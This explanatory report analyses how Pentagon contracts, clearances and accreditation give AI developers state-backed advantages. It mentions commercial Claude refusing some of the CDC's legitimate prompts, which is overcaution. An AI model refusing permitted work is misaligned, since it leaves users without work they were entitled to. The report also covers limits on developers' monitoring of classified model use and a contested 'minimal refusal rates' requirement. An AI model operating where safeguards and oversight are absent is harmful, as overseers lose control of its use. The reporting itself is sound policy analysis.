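# Military and National-Security Integration as a Source of Unequal Power Among AI Developers

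## What military integration is and how it could separate equal developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability, now sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to businesses and the public. Suppose two of them have models that score about equally on standard tests, but the US Department of Defense has approved only one to work on its classified networks, where analysts use the model to sort reports and planners use it to draft orders. The other serves only ordinary customers. What can the approved company do or get that the other cannot?

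Military integration is the set of contracts, approvals, cleared staff and technical connections that bring a developer's models into defense and intelligence work. State-backed influence is whatever a developer can obtain or affect because of its ties to a government, holding the quality of its model equal. Quality has to be held equal because militaries try to buy good models. A company may have won both a defense contract and the attention of officials because its model is good, and then the contract would not explain the attention.

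Comparing developers at benchmark parity (about equal scores on standard capability tests) removes most but not all of this confusion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that users of one military system liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Anthropic's Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael's department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, which is a reason to discount the ranking. Still, speed is a real difference that a capability score can miss. Integration can also begin before a developer has any score to compare. In a July 2026 letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Department had agreed to put the technology of Reflection, a startup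 that had not yet publicly released a model, on its classified networks.

The American customers include the armed services, the combatant commands (which run operations in a region or in a field such as cyber) and the intelligence agencies, some of which belong to the Department of Defense. That has been the department's legal name since 1949, but the administration has called it the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, and court papers from 2026 often do too. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed the adoption of AI, made the July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, is now part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which sells satellite services to governments under the brand Starshield. An agreement with SpaceX can therefore cover Grok. According to *The Business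 of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), SpaceX was already among the forty largest defense contractors by 2025 revenue, and the youngest of them, so the merger put a model developer inside a firm with large military contracts of its own.

### Five possible gains

Revenue is the easiest gain to count, but also the easiest to overstate. Each of the July 2025 contracts had a ceiling of $200 million, and the Department may pay less than that. The larger sums may lie outside the contract. Anthropic told a federal court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This is a litigant's own estimate, but it suggests that a developer's standing with the military affects what it can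 sell to the many firms that also work for the military.

A developer may also gain access to users and their problems. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) lists the companies' better understanding of national-security needs among the expected benefits of the office's awards. Anthropic had already used feedback from national-security customers to build Claude Gov, a set of models for those customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025). A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside combatant commands.

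User counts can overstate how much a developer learns from military customers. The Department counted more than 1.3 million employees using its AI tools within five months, but Anthropic could not see the prompts that military users typed into Claude. A developer has to learn from such customers through conversations, test results and engineers on site, so a company with a million military users and no engineers among them might learn little.

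Information is harder for an outsider to buy. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of paperwork on the July 2025 deals, which reporters obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four agreements contain a two-way information-sharing clause that allows the Department to give the companies test datasets built around military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A rival without a contract could build an equally capable model and still not know which tasks the Department will want done in two years, or how it will grade them. However, the clause only permits this sharing, and the heavily redacted papers do not show how much the companies received.

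The same agreements give the developers a voice in policy. The companies agree to comment on the Department's strategies for adopting frontier AI, join tabletop exercises (discussion-based simulations of crises) and forecast the risks of upcoming models. According to the contracts, the Department wants this help because the developers can see the next wave of models coming and it wants "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. The Department and Khlaaf can both be right, because the company selling a model usually knows the most about it before release.

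A developer does not always need a contract to have a voice in the military's AI strategy, though. In 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in a special reserve unit to help guide that strategy. Toh and Ayoub note that the Army gave assurances that the executives would take no part in its dealings with private contractors. Neither Meta nor Thinking Machines Lab was among the four companies that received the CDAO's awards that summer.

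Protection from rivals or regulators is the gain with the least evidence, though approval processes do slow newcomers. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company handle classified information, took 18 months. OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before it joined the tools approved for unclassified military work in August 2026, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). By then, Google's Gemini had been on the Pentagon's internal AI portal, GenAI.mil, since the end of 2025.

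Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had needed US government approval to restore some access to its Mythos 5 model, because officials saw a possible threat to national security. Developers benefit from the goodwill of a government that can regulate access to their products in this way. But the episode is not evidence that military suppliers get easier treatment, because Anthropic won the approval four months after the President had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

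### Use, dependence and influence

A state may use a developer's model, it may depend on that model, and the developer may be able to affect what the state does. Each of these can exist to some degree without the next. Much writing on this subject concludes too quickly that a company has power over an army because the army uses its model.

The Pentagon's use of Claude shows that a developer can supply a military without controlling how its model is used. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Once a Claude model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what people did with it, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. Anthropic's limits on military use were written into a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. When a reporter asked Dario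 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a particular airstrike on Iran, he did not know.

A customer depends on a supplier to the extent that it lacks alternatives. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and said it would have been a mistake even without a quarrel, since a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors. That is a strong argument for the Department's policy of buying from several developers, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's conduct. Michael was also admitting that the Department had been dependent. Dependence strengthens a supplier's bargaining position for roughly as long as the customer takes to replace it, and by September 2026, according to Michael, the Department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models.

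A developer has influence in the strict sense when the state acts differently because of it. Anthropic sought such influence when it asked the Department to keep contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the country fights, and that a vendor who can forbid a lawful operation holds a veto no voters gave it. Anthropic argues that a developer knows where its model fails, that Claude was not reliable enough for those two uses, and that a supplier may decline to sell for a purpose it thinks unsafe. The Department refused the terms and in March 2026 designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from covered government systems. A trial court ruled that designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court upheld a separate one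 in September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The state can also influence the developer, and the same contract can give each influence over the other. One document released in the lawsuit describes OpenAI models for national-security work that would have "minimal refusal rates", so they would seldom decline a request. OpenAI says that the Department proposed this wording in a draft and dropped it when the company objected, and the Department says that no active contract contains it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer had earlier confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, the Department tried to reshape a product and OpenAI had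 enough standing to refuse, but if the wording survived, the state got its way. In either case, a developer that did not work with the military would not have had to answer the request.

### Four test cases

A definition of state-backed influence should give sensible answers in cases where use, dependence and influence come apart. Four such cases are useful.

The simplest comparison is the one from the opening, between a cleared developer and an equally capable one without a clearance. Any advantage the first company has because of its clearance may be state-backed influence. Real pairs rarely differ only in clearance, because companies that seek clearances also tend to have larger sales teams, older ties to cloud providers and more connections in Washington. Comparing Anthropic with its earlier self comes close, since it held a Top Secret facility clearance and then lost its military business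 while its models stayed at the frontier.

A harder case is the open-weight developer, which publishes its model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Meta does this with its Llama models, and Deccan Herald noted when Meta opened them to American defense agencies that other companies and governments can freely copy them. An army could download such a model, build a planning system on it without telling the developer, and come to depend on it. The developer would earn nothing, learn nothing and be unable to withdraw what it had already published. A definition that treated military use as influence would credit the developer with power over a customer it does not know it has. The developer might still benefit indirectly if wide adoption made its model the standard on which others build, and Meta has argued that American open models should become that standard.

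A sole supplier whose access the state can cancel at will raises the opposite problem. The state depends on the developer, perhaps heavily, and the developer has revenue, cleared staff and regular contact with officials, but the state can take all of these advantages away. Whether the company has influence, or only a valuable position that obliges it to keep the state happy, depends on what happens when the two want different things.

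Finally, an integrator builds the system soldiers use and places other companies' models inside it. Palantir, a data-analysis company with no frontier model of its own, had $903 million in defense revenue in fiscal 2025. The Army has combined 75 Palantir contracts into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Anthropic reached military users partly through Palantir's systems. Benchmark parity doesn't apply to Palantir because it has no model to test. If Palantir still enjoys the gains described above, and more securely than the developers whose models it installs, then those gains come from its place in the customer's systems and depend little on building the best model.

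### How the developers came to seek military work

Several of these companies initially limited their military work. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that protests in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, led Google to let its contract lapse and promise not to build weapons or certain surveillance systems. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 10, 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or injure people. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that a spokesperson said the company wanted clarity for national-security uses that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

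Anthropic's approach was narrower at first. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. *Scoop* (Axios, 2025) described plans in October 2025 to permit cyber operations with a human in the loop. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

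Meta made an exception to its own ban on military use in November 2024. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), the company's president of global affairs, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and a dozen other partners that would bring Llama to government. He argued that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models. Google dropped its 2018 promises in February 2025. In its statement, *Responsible AI*, the company described a global competition for AI leadership and called on companies and governments with shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

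None of these announcements mentions a government demand, and the companies had enough commercial reasons to change their rules. The prospect of contracts may have partly taken the place of government pressure, though the public statements do not show whether it did. Military business was still small when most of the rules changed. Fortune (2024) described the military's generative AI work in November 2024 as mostly small projects and tests. Eight months later, the CDAO made its four awards, three of them to companies that had relaxed their restrictions since the start of 2024.

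## The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI developers

OpenAI won the first award on June 16, 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won theirs on July 14. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) value each agreement at $200 million and describe the same task, developing prototype AI capabilities for "warfighting and enterprise domains". They also show that the Department committed only $1,999,998 to each company at signing, or $7,999,992 in all, which is 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out at the time that the rest depended on options that the CDAO was free not to use. xAI's award is easy to miss in the July notice because it went to a company named AIQ Phase LLC.

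HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal procurement entry for OpenAI's award, shows that by March 31, 2026, the Department had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the recorded value by one dollar. A month earlier, OpenAI had signed an amendment taking its models onto classified networks, so a large expansion of the work had barely changed the spending data. The entries for Anthropic (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*), Google (HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*) and xAI (HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*) date from August 2025 and give a two-year term ending in July 2027 and the same $2 million each. These figures are commitments, and the entries do not show how much the Department has paid. Money for classified work may also run through other accounts.

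OpenAI (2025) called its agreement a pilot program and gave mostly administrative examples, such as improving health care for service members and their families, but also included cyber defense. An OpenAI official said that company policy still prohibited using its products to develop or use weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Anthropic promised prototypes fine-tuned, or further trained, on the Department's data. Kelly (2025), who runs federal sales at Google's public-sector arm, announced Google's award, and DefenseScoop reported that the company would supply models and its Tensor Processing Units, chips it designs for AI. The CDAO wanted AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps rather than only answering a question as a chatbot does.

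### How a prototype can lead to a production contract

All four awards are other transaction agreements, which the law defines as transactions other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Most federal purchasing rules therefore do not apply, and the Pentagon and each developer can negotiate fairly freely over payment milestones, data rights and intellectual property.

The law does limit who may receive one. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the Department has to meet one of four conditions:

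- at least one "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part;
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the form.

A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, one that has not done Pentagon work under the government's full cost-accounting rules in the past year. It can be any size; HigherGov, for example, lists Google as both a large business and a nontraditional participant.

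The work also has to be a prototype. This can be a first working model of a machine, but it can also be a business process, a pilot of commercial technology for a defense purpose, or a demonstration that something is useful in operations. A trial of an existing chatbot in a personnel office could qualify.

Larger agreements need more approvals. For a prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office has to state in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official makes the decision, and the Department has to notify Congress 30 days in advance. Officials apply these thresholds to each agreement separately, according to *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers. The four awards had a combined ceiling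 of $800 million, but none was large enough to require notifying Congress. This may not have been deliberate, since buying from four rival companies takes four agreements in any case.

A company that successfully completes its prototype becomes eligible for a production contract, which lets the Department keep using the result or use it more widely. The Department may award that contract without inviting other bids if it chose the company for the prototype through competitive procedures. An official must find in writing that the project met its main technical goals, satisfied the measures set out in the agreement, or produced an unexpectedly good result. The official can make this finding before the project ends, and for only part of it. A developer could therefore win a production contract for a document-search tool while its other prototypes were still unfinished.

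The statute permits this even if the request for proposals did not mention production. The Pentagon's rules for ordinary procurement contracts are stricter. *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts* requires both the solicitation and the prototype agreement to have provided for the later contract.

The notice that announced OpenAI's award also includes such a contract. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, received up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. The Navy took no competing bids, citing the exception for production that follows a prototype, and committed about $30 million for that fiscal year, about 15 times what the Pentagon committed to OpenAI the same day.

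This option is worth more to a developer than the ceiling, which only limits what the Department may pay for the prototype. The Department can spend far less than that. A production contract can be larger. If two developers' models perform equally well on benchmarks but only one developer has completed a prototype, the Department can buy from that developer without letting the other bid.

The advantage has limits. All four companies started with it, so it protected them from outsiders more than from one another. A production contract above $100 million also requires a senior official to find that this form of agreement is essential to critical national security objectives and to notify Congress. The Department can also bring in new companies at any time. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Department's May 2026 agreements for classified networks included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services,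 Nvidia and Reflection, none of which had won a CDAO award the previous summer.

A developer with an agreement can also expand its work without a production contract. OpenAI got onto the classified networks through an amendment to its 2025 agreement.

### What the public cannot see

Other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, because they fall outside the main federal procurement rules. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that a second federal database lists them, but that the administration has been phasing out anonymous access to it. Since late February 2026, the database's website has redirected visitors to a site that requires an account.

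Poulson's main example is a contract almost nobody had discussed. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a one-year agreement to provide "AI platform training" to U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. HigherGov lists its value as $3.5 million, all of it committed. That is 75% more than the Department had committed under the better-known $200 million award, so ranking OpenAI's military contracts by headline value would put these two in the wrong order.

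The databases can also contain false entries. Poulson found two invented $1 subawards to OpenAI, which a security researcher had inserted to demonstrate a weakness and then reported to the government.

Congress's auditors can also lack access to a company's records. An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments normally has to let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine those records. But a company is exempt if it signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. The contracting office can also waive the requirement in the public interest if it first explains the waiver to Congress and the Comptroller General.

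Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. An adversary could learn where military staff are struggling from a full list of the jobs that the military wants AI to do, and a developer's prices and technical plans would help its competitors. But outsiders could not learn what the four companies had agreed to do until The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with its lawsuit, obtained the contract papers. Even then, the government redacted its descriptions of all the work that later versions had added to the original list.

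### What the developers give and get

The table shows what information the Pentagon and the companies agreed to give each other, based on the contract terms The Intercept found. The term on adversary briefings comes from Google's agreement, and the other terms apply to all four companies.

| Subject | What the developer gives | What the Department may give |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access to its best language models; briefings on their performance and on likely future models | Datasets for testing models on military uses |
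| Threats | Briefings on how adversaries use AI | Briefings on missions and threats |
| Strategy | Comments on plans for adopting frontier AI | Plans and strategies for future adoption |
| Risk | Forecasts of dangers from coming models | No matching item |

Besides joining the tabletop exercises, Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI.

The companies promised to provide the items in the middle column, but the Department can decide how much of the right-hand column to share. A developer could therefore meet every obligation and get little in return.

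The test datasets may be the most valuable item. Suppose two models score equally on public tests, but one developer has also seen the datasets the Department uses to judge performance on, say, intelligence summaries. That developer can find and correct its model's mistakes on those tasks before the next purchase. Its model might then be better for military work, even though the public scores still showed a tie. The Department still has a good reason to share the data, since it wants models that work on its problems and the public tests were not built for them.

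The exchange also gives the Department influence over the developers' products. The contracts refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the papers showed much closer integration than outsiders had understood. In Goodfriend's view, this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The papers support the claim about integration better than the doubt about limits, because close cooperation on a product does not prove that a contractual limit has failed. The "System Oversight" section for OpenAI's work on classified networks might help to settle the matter, but it is entirely redacted. The papers released on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting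 for those companies' classified-network contracts.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, gives the company's account of the work. Anthropic agreed to identify and develop possible uses with the Department and eventually to design a prototype. It spent its time under the agreement identifying and developing uses, and says the Department judged Claude the best choice for some of the proposals. In the fall of 2025, the two sides began negotiating a further agreement to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Department asked for "all lawful uses" during those talks.

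### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Ranking targets can be a lawful part of a military planner's job, so the armed forces have an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals. Anthropic had already accepted that reasoning to some degree. In its complaint, the company says Claude Gov is less likely than the civilian model to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

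The disputed OpenAI document goes further by making a low refusal rate part of the product's definition. According to The Intercept, version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement includes this requirement in its definition of the "OpenAI Mission Models" that the company had to test and refine.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that this was the final text. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, that records the company's agreement to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer also called the text the signed version, but retracted this hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI.

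OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had rejected the language in a draft and had never agreed to it. The government's lawyer later said that the released document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The February 6 signature is compatible with this account if two different texts carried the same version number. The Department's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, since it covers only "active" contracts and leaves open what an earlier one contained. The version that OpenAI signed on February 27 keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

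Nobody disputes that the Department asked for the wording. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute takes the phrase to mean a model with few or no safeguards. Khlaaf also objects to private companies deciding which safeguards should constrain a state at war, and the Department would agree with that objection.

The wording matters because a developer may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the model refuses such requests, those limits hold even when nobody from the company is watching. But OpenAI has to rely on the Department to honor the contract, or on its own engineers to notice a breach, if the model almost never refuses. For the Department, trained refusals are a defect because they can also block lawful orders that the developer never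 thought about.

### What the money can explain

The $200 million ceiling, spread evenly over two years, comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 1.8% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, as Fortune reported that November from a securities filing. The same $25 million would have been about 0.15% of that, but Anthropic's award had already ended after its falling-out with the Pentagon in February 2026, according to DW. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at signing, or about $250,000 a quarter, which was less than 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue when the agreement began.

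The award was also small relative to OpenAI's revenue. Breaking Defense calculated that $200 million was 2% of the company's $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, but the ceiling covers two years, so the annual share is closer to 1%. OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025.

Payments this small do little to explain why the large developers wanted the work. Their prices elsewhere in government also suggest they were not looking for quick revenue. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). The following month, xAI offered Grok for 42 cents, which GSA (2025) described as the lowest price to date. The developers may have wanted later contracts, experience with a demanding customer, or the reassurance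 that military approval gives to banks and hospitals. Any of these motives would fit the prices, and the contract figures cannot show which mattered most.

The sums also suggest that the Department could apply little pressure by withholding payment. A company that cares enough about a contract term can give up 1.8% of its revenue, let alone 0.15%. The government's wider measures threatened much more. Anthropic said in its March 2026 complaint that these measures had put hundreds of millions of dollars in private contracts at risk in the near term. This is again a litigant's estimate, but it exceeds the award's full ceiling. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, and infers that the dispute had not burdened the company financially. The figures show that Anthropic kept growing, but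 not how fast it would have grown without the dispute.

A small developer with revenue of $50 million a quarter, by contrast, would increase its revenue by half if it received the full ceiling, and it might change its product or its usage rules to keep that income. The Department's money could therefore have the most influence over small developers, which received none of the 2025 awards.

### Who was left out

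The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave general reasons for its choice. It said that frontier AI companies lead the development of the most advanced models, research how to use them, and work on both their benefits and their risks. It also wanted the best talent based in the United States. Its announcement does not name any company that it considered and rejected, so explanations for particular omissions rely partly on inference.

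By the CDAO's description, Meta arguably qualified for an award. But the Department had less need for an agreement with Meta because Llama is open-weight and defense agencies could already use it. Although Meta received no award, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* lists it among the companies that had entered new partnerships since the spring of 2025 to offer their products to federal agencies.

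Microsoft was probably absent for a different reason. Its Azure cloud service already offered OpenAI's models to the military, and had won approval for the highest classification level months before OpenAI received its award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). By dealing directly with OpenAI, the CDAO gained access to the people who trained the models. The form of agreement was no obstacle to Microsoft, since the Army had used an other-transaction agreement for the company's augmented-reality goggles, with a ceiling of $22 billion, in a program that Poulson calls "ill-fated".

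Smaller developers were ineligible almost by definition, since the CDAO wanted companies at the frontier. They could still try to reach military users through systems that offer several companies' models. The CDAO's announcement mentions some of these, including an Army workspace for language models and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs. A developer that takes this route may gain users but not the briefings, datasets and policy discussions that came with the four awards.

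The inclusion of xAI drew more criticism than any of the omissions. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), a former Pentagon contracting official said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. The office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* cites reports that nobody had considered xAI for such work before March 2025. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, was then working for the administration. But he left the government in May and quarreled publicly with the President before the July award, which makes simple favoritism harder to infer. xAI also met the CDAO's stated test because Grok was a frontier model, though other factors may also have helped it.

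Warren asked the Department how xAI's contract differed from the others. The public notice gives xAI's contract the same value, initial commitment and description of work as Anthropic's and Google's. The procurement database lists all four awards as competed but does not give the number of bidders. That listing could matter later for xAI, because the Department may award a production contract without competition only if it used competitive procedures to choose the company for the prototype.

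## Accreditation for classified networks and security clearances

A contract allows the Department to pay for a model, but officials still have to approve the cloud service that runs it and the system where people will use it. For classified work, the government also vets the company and each employee who will see classified information. A newcomer has to wait for these approvals, while an established supplier has already been through them.

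| Approval | Who grants it | What officials examine | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification | A government-wide program at the General Services Administration | Basic security of a commercial cloud service | One cloud service |
| Provisional authorization | Defense Information Systems Agency | Additional military security requirements | One cloud service, up to a set Impact Level |
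| Authority to operate | An official in the organization that will use the system | The risk to that organization's own data | The finished system |
| Facility clearance | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Ownership, managers, legal record and need for access | The company |
| Personnel clearance | For most defense contractors, the same agency | A person's background | One employee |

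None of these approvals covers a model by itself, so the same version of Claude or ChatGPT can be approved in one cloud service but not in another.

### Approving the cloud service and the finished system

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives a cloud service one security review that every federal agency can reuse, though each agency still has to decide whether to use the service. The program now calls a FedRAMP "authorization" a "certification" because many people had taken the old term to mean permission across the whole government, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Rules that took effect in July 2026 replaced the Low, Moderate and High ratings with Classes B, C and D, and added a Class A for companies that plan to qualify for a higher class later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

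FedRAMP reviews took more than a year on average in mid-2024, as GSA (2025) acknowledged when it announced a faster process. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports that the agency said the wait was about five weeks by August 2025.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, adds military requirements to this review. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts data into four Impact Levels. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, and a service with a FedRAMP Moderate or High rating qualifies automatically. Level 4 is for "controlled unclassified information", which law or policy requires agencies to protect. Level 5 is for such information when it needs more protection, and for unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for information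 classified up to Secret.

For Levels 4 to 6, some part of the Department has to sponsor the service. An accredited outside assessor tests its security, DISA's staff review the results, and a DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. The tests include who can access the data, how the provider separates it from other customers' data, and how the provider reports a break-in. They don't measure accuracy, so a service could pass while running a model that invents facts.

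Level 6 is much more demanding for a small company. The provider has to build what is in effect a second copy of its commercial service for one group of customers, on infrastructure separate from everything else it operates, and connect it to the military's Secret network. It also needs a facility clearance, cleared staff and a contract with a federal agency.

Each authorization covers only one of a company's services. Amazon's cloud division, for example, says it has Level 2 approval for its ordinary eastern and western US regions, Levels 4 and 5 for a separate government cloud, and Level 6 for its Secret Region. A developer that runs its software on an approved cloud inherits that cloud's security compliance and can skip much of the testing of buildings and servers. The developer's service still needs its own authorization, which it may lose if the cloud loses approval. DISA also reviews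 changes of ownership and asks for six months' notice, which matters to startups that hope to be acquired.

After DISA approves a service, an official in the organization that will use it has to accept the risk to that organization's data by granting an authority to operate. An Army logistics office and a Navy planning staff could each need one for the same chatbot. DISA can avoid this repetition by granting an enterprise-wide authority that any part of the Department may rely on, so one decision can open a very large market to a developer.

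DISA's guide does not cover work above Secret. Top Secret networks follow separate rules, and the customer agencies have more say. According to OpenAI's job notice *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, the manager would handle "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence that people need both a clearance and specific permission to see, and special access programs, which have even tighter limits. The duties include getting secure rooms accredited and following each customer's own rules on access. OpenAI also wants someone who knows when one agency will accept another's approvals, which suggests that agencies do not always do so.

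### Clearing the company

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants facility clearances to companies, not buildings. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must first sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information to carry out a classified contract, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI*, a briefing by a DCSA official (Kitzman, 2025).

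This requirement can trap a newcomer, which needs classified work to get a clearance but cannot do that work without one. Jones reports in *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* that DCSA was rejecting 53% of sponsorship requests in March 2023. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, lists the lack of an obvious need for classified access among the five main reasons for rejection. A developer that only hopes to win classified work may therefore be unable to get a clearance.

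The company also has to be organized and located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and have senior managers who can get clearances themselves. DCSA then looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Legally, this exists if a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's decisions in a way that could expose protected information or harm performance of the contract, even if it has never used that power.

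AI developers raise very large sums, so this check could matter a lot to them. A foreign state's investment fund with a board seat would presumably worry DCSA more than a small passive shareholder would. The agency and the company can negotiate safeguards, and some companies set up a subsidiary that does only US government work, according to *Facility security clearance basics*, a law firm's guide published on Cooley GO.

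The published deadlines apply mainly to the applicant. A company has 20 days to upload its documents and 45 days to submit its managers' applications for personal clearances. DCSA does not commit to a decision date and says publicly that it cannot provide a timeline for clearances "due to many variables".

### Why uncleared engineers cannot see their own model at work

A company's clearance does not cover its engineers, who need their own. According to Jones, in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 a Secret clearance took 109 days from start to finish and a Top Secret clearance took 220 days. The government's targets were 40 and 75 days, respectively. A cleared person also needs a work-related reason to see any particular piece of classified information.

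A prompt to a model on a Secret network may contain part of a classified report, and the model's answer may repeat it. The record of the exchange is then classified too, so an engineer without a clearance is not allowed to read it, even one who trained the model.

Suppose an analyst notices that the model keeps confusing two types of missile. A cleared engineer from the developer could examine the mistake but could not send the conversation to the uncleared team that might correct it. The engineer would have to describe the problem in unclassified terms or invent an unclassified example that produces the same error. Either could omit the detail that explains the failure.

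Problems with a model are much easier to fix when the work is not secret. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the civilian public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to an August 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to correct it. On a classified network, the company might hear only that something had gone wrong.

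A security clearance does not let a developer see how its model is used unless the customer also grants access. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance but still could not directly see how the Department used Claude. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different arrangement for OpenAI's classified work, in which the company supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software there, and has cleared engineers helping the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI's staff could notice a forbidden use that Anthropic would have missed. Outsiders cannot check how much those staff see, because the government redacted the part of the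 contract on oversight.

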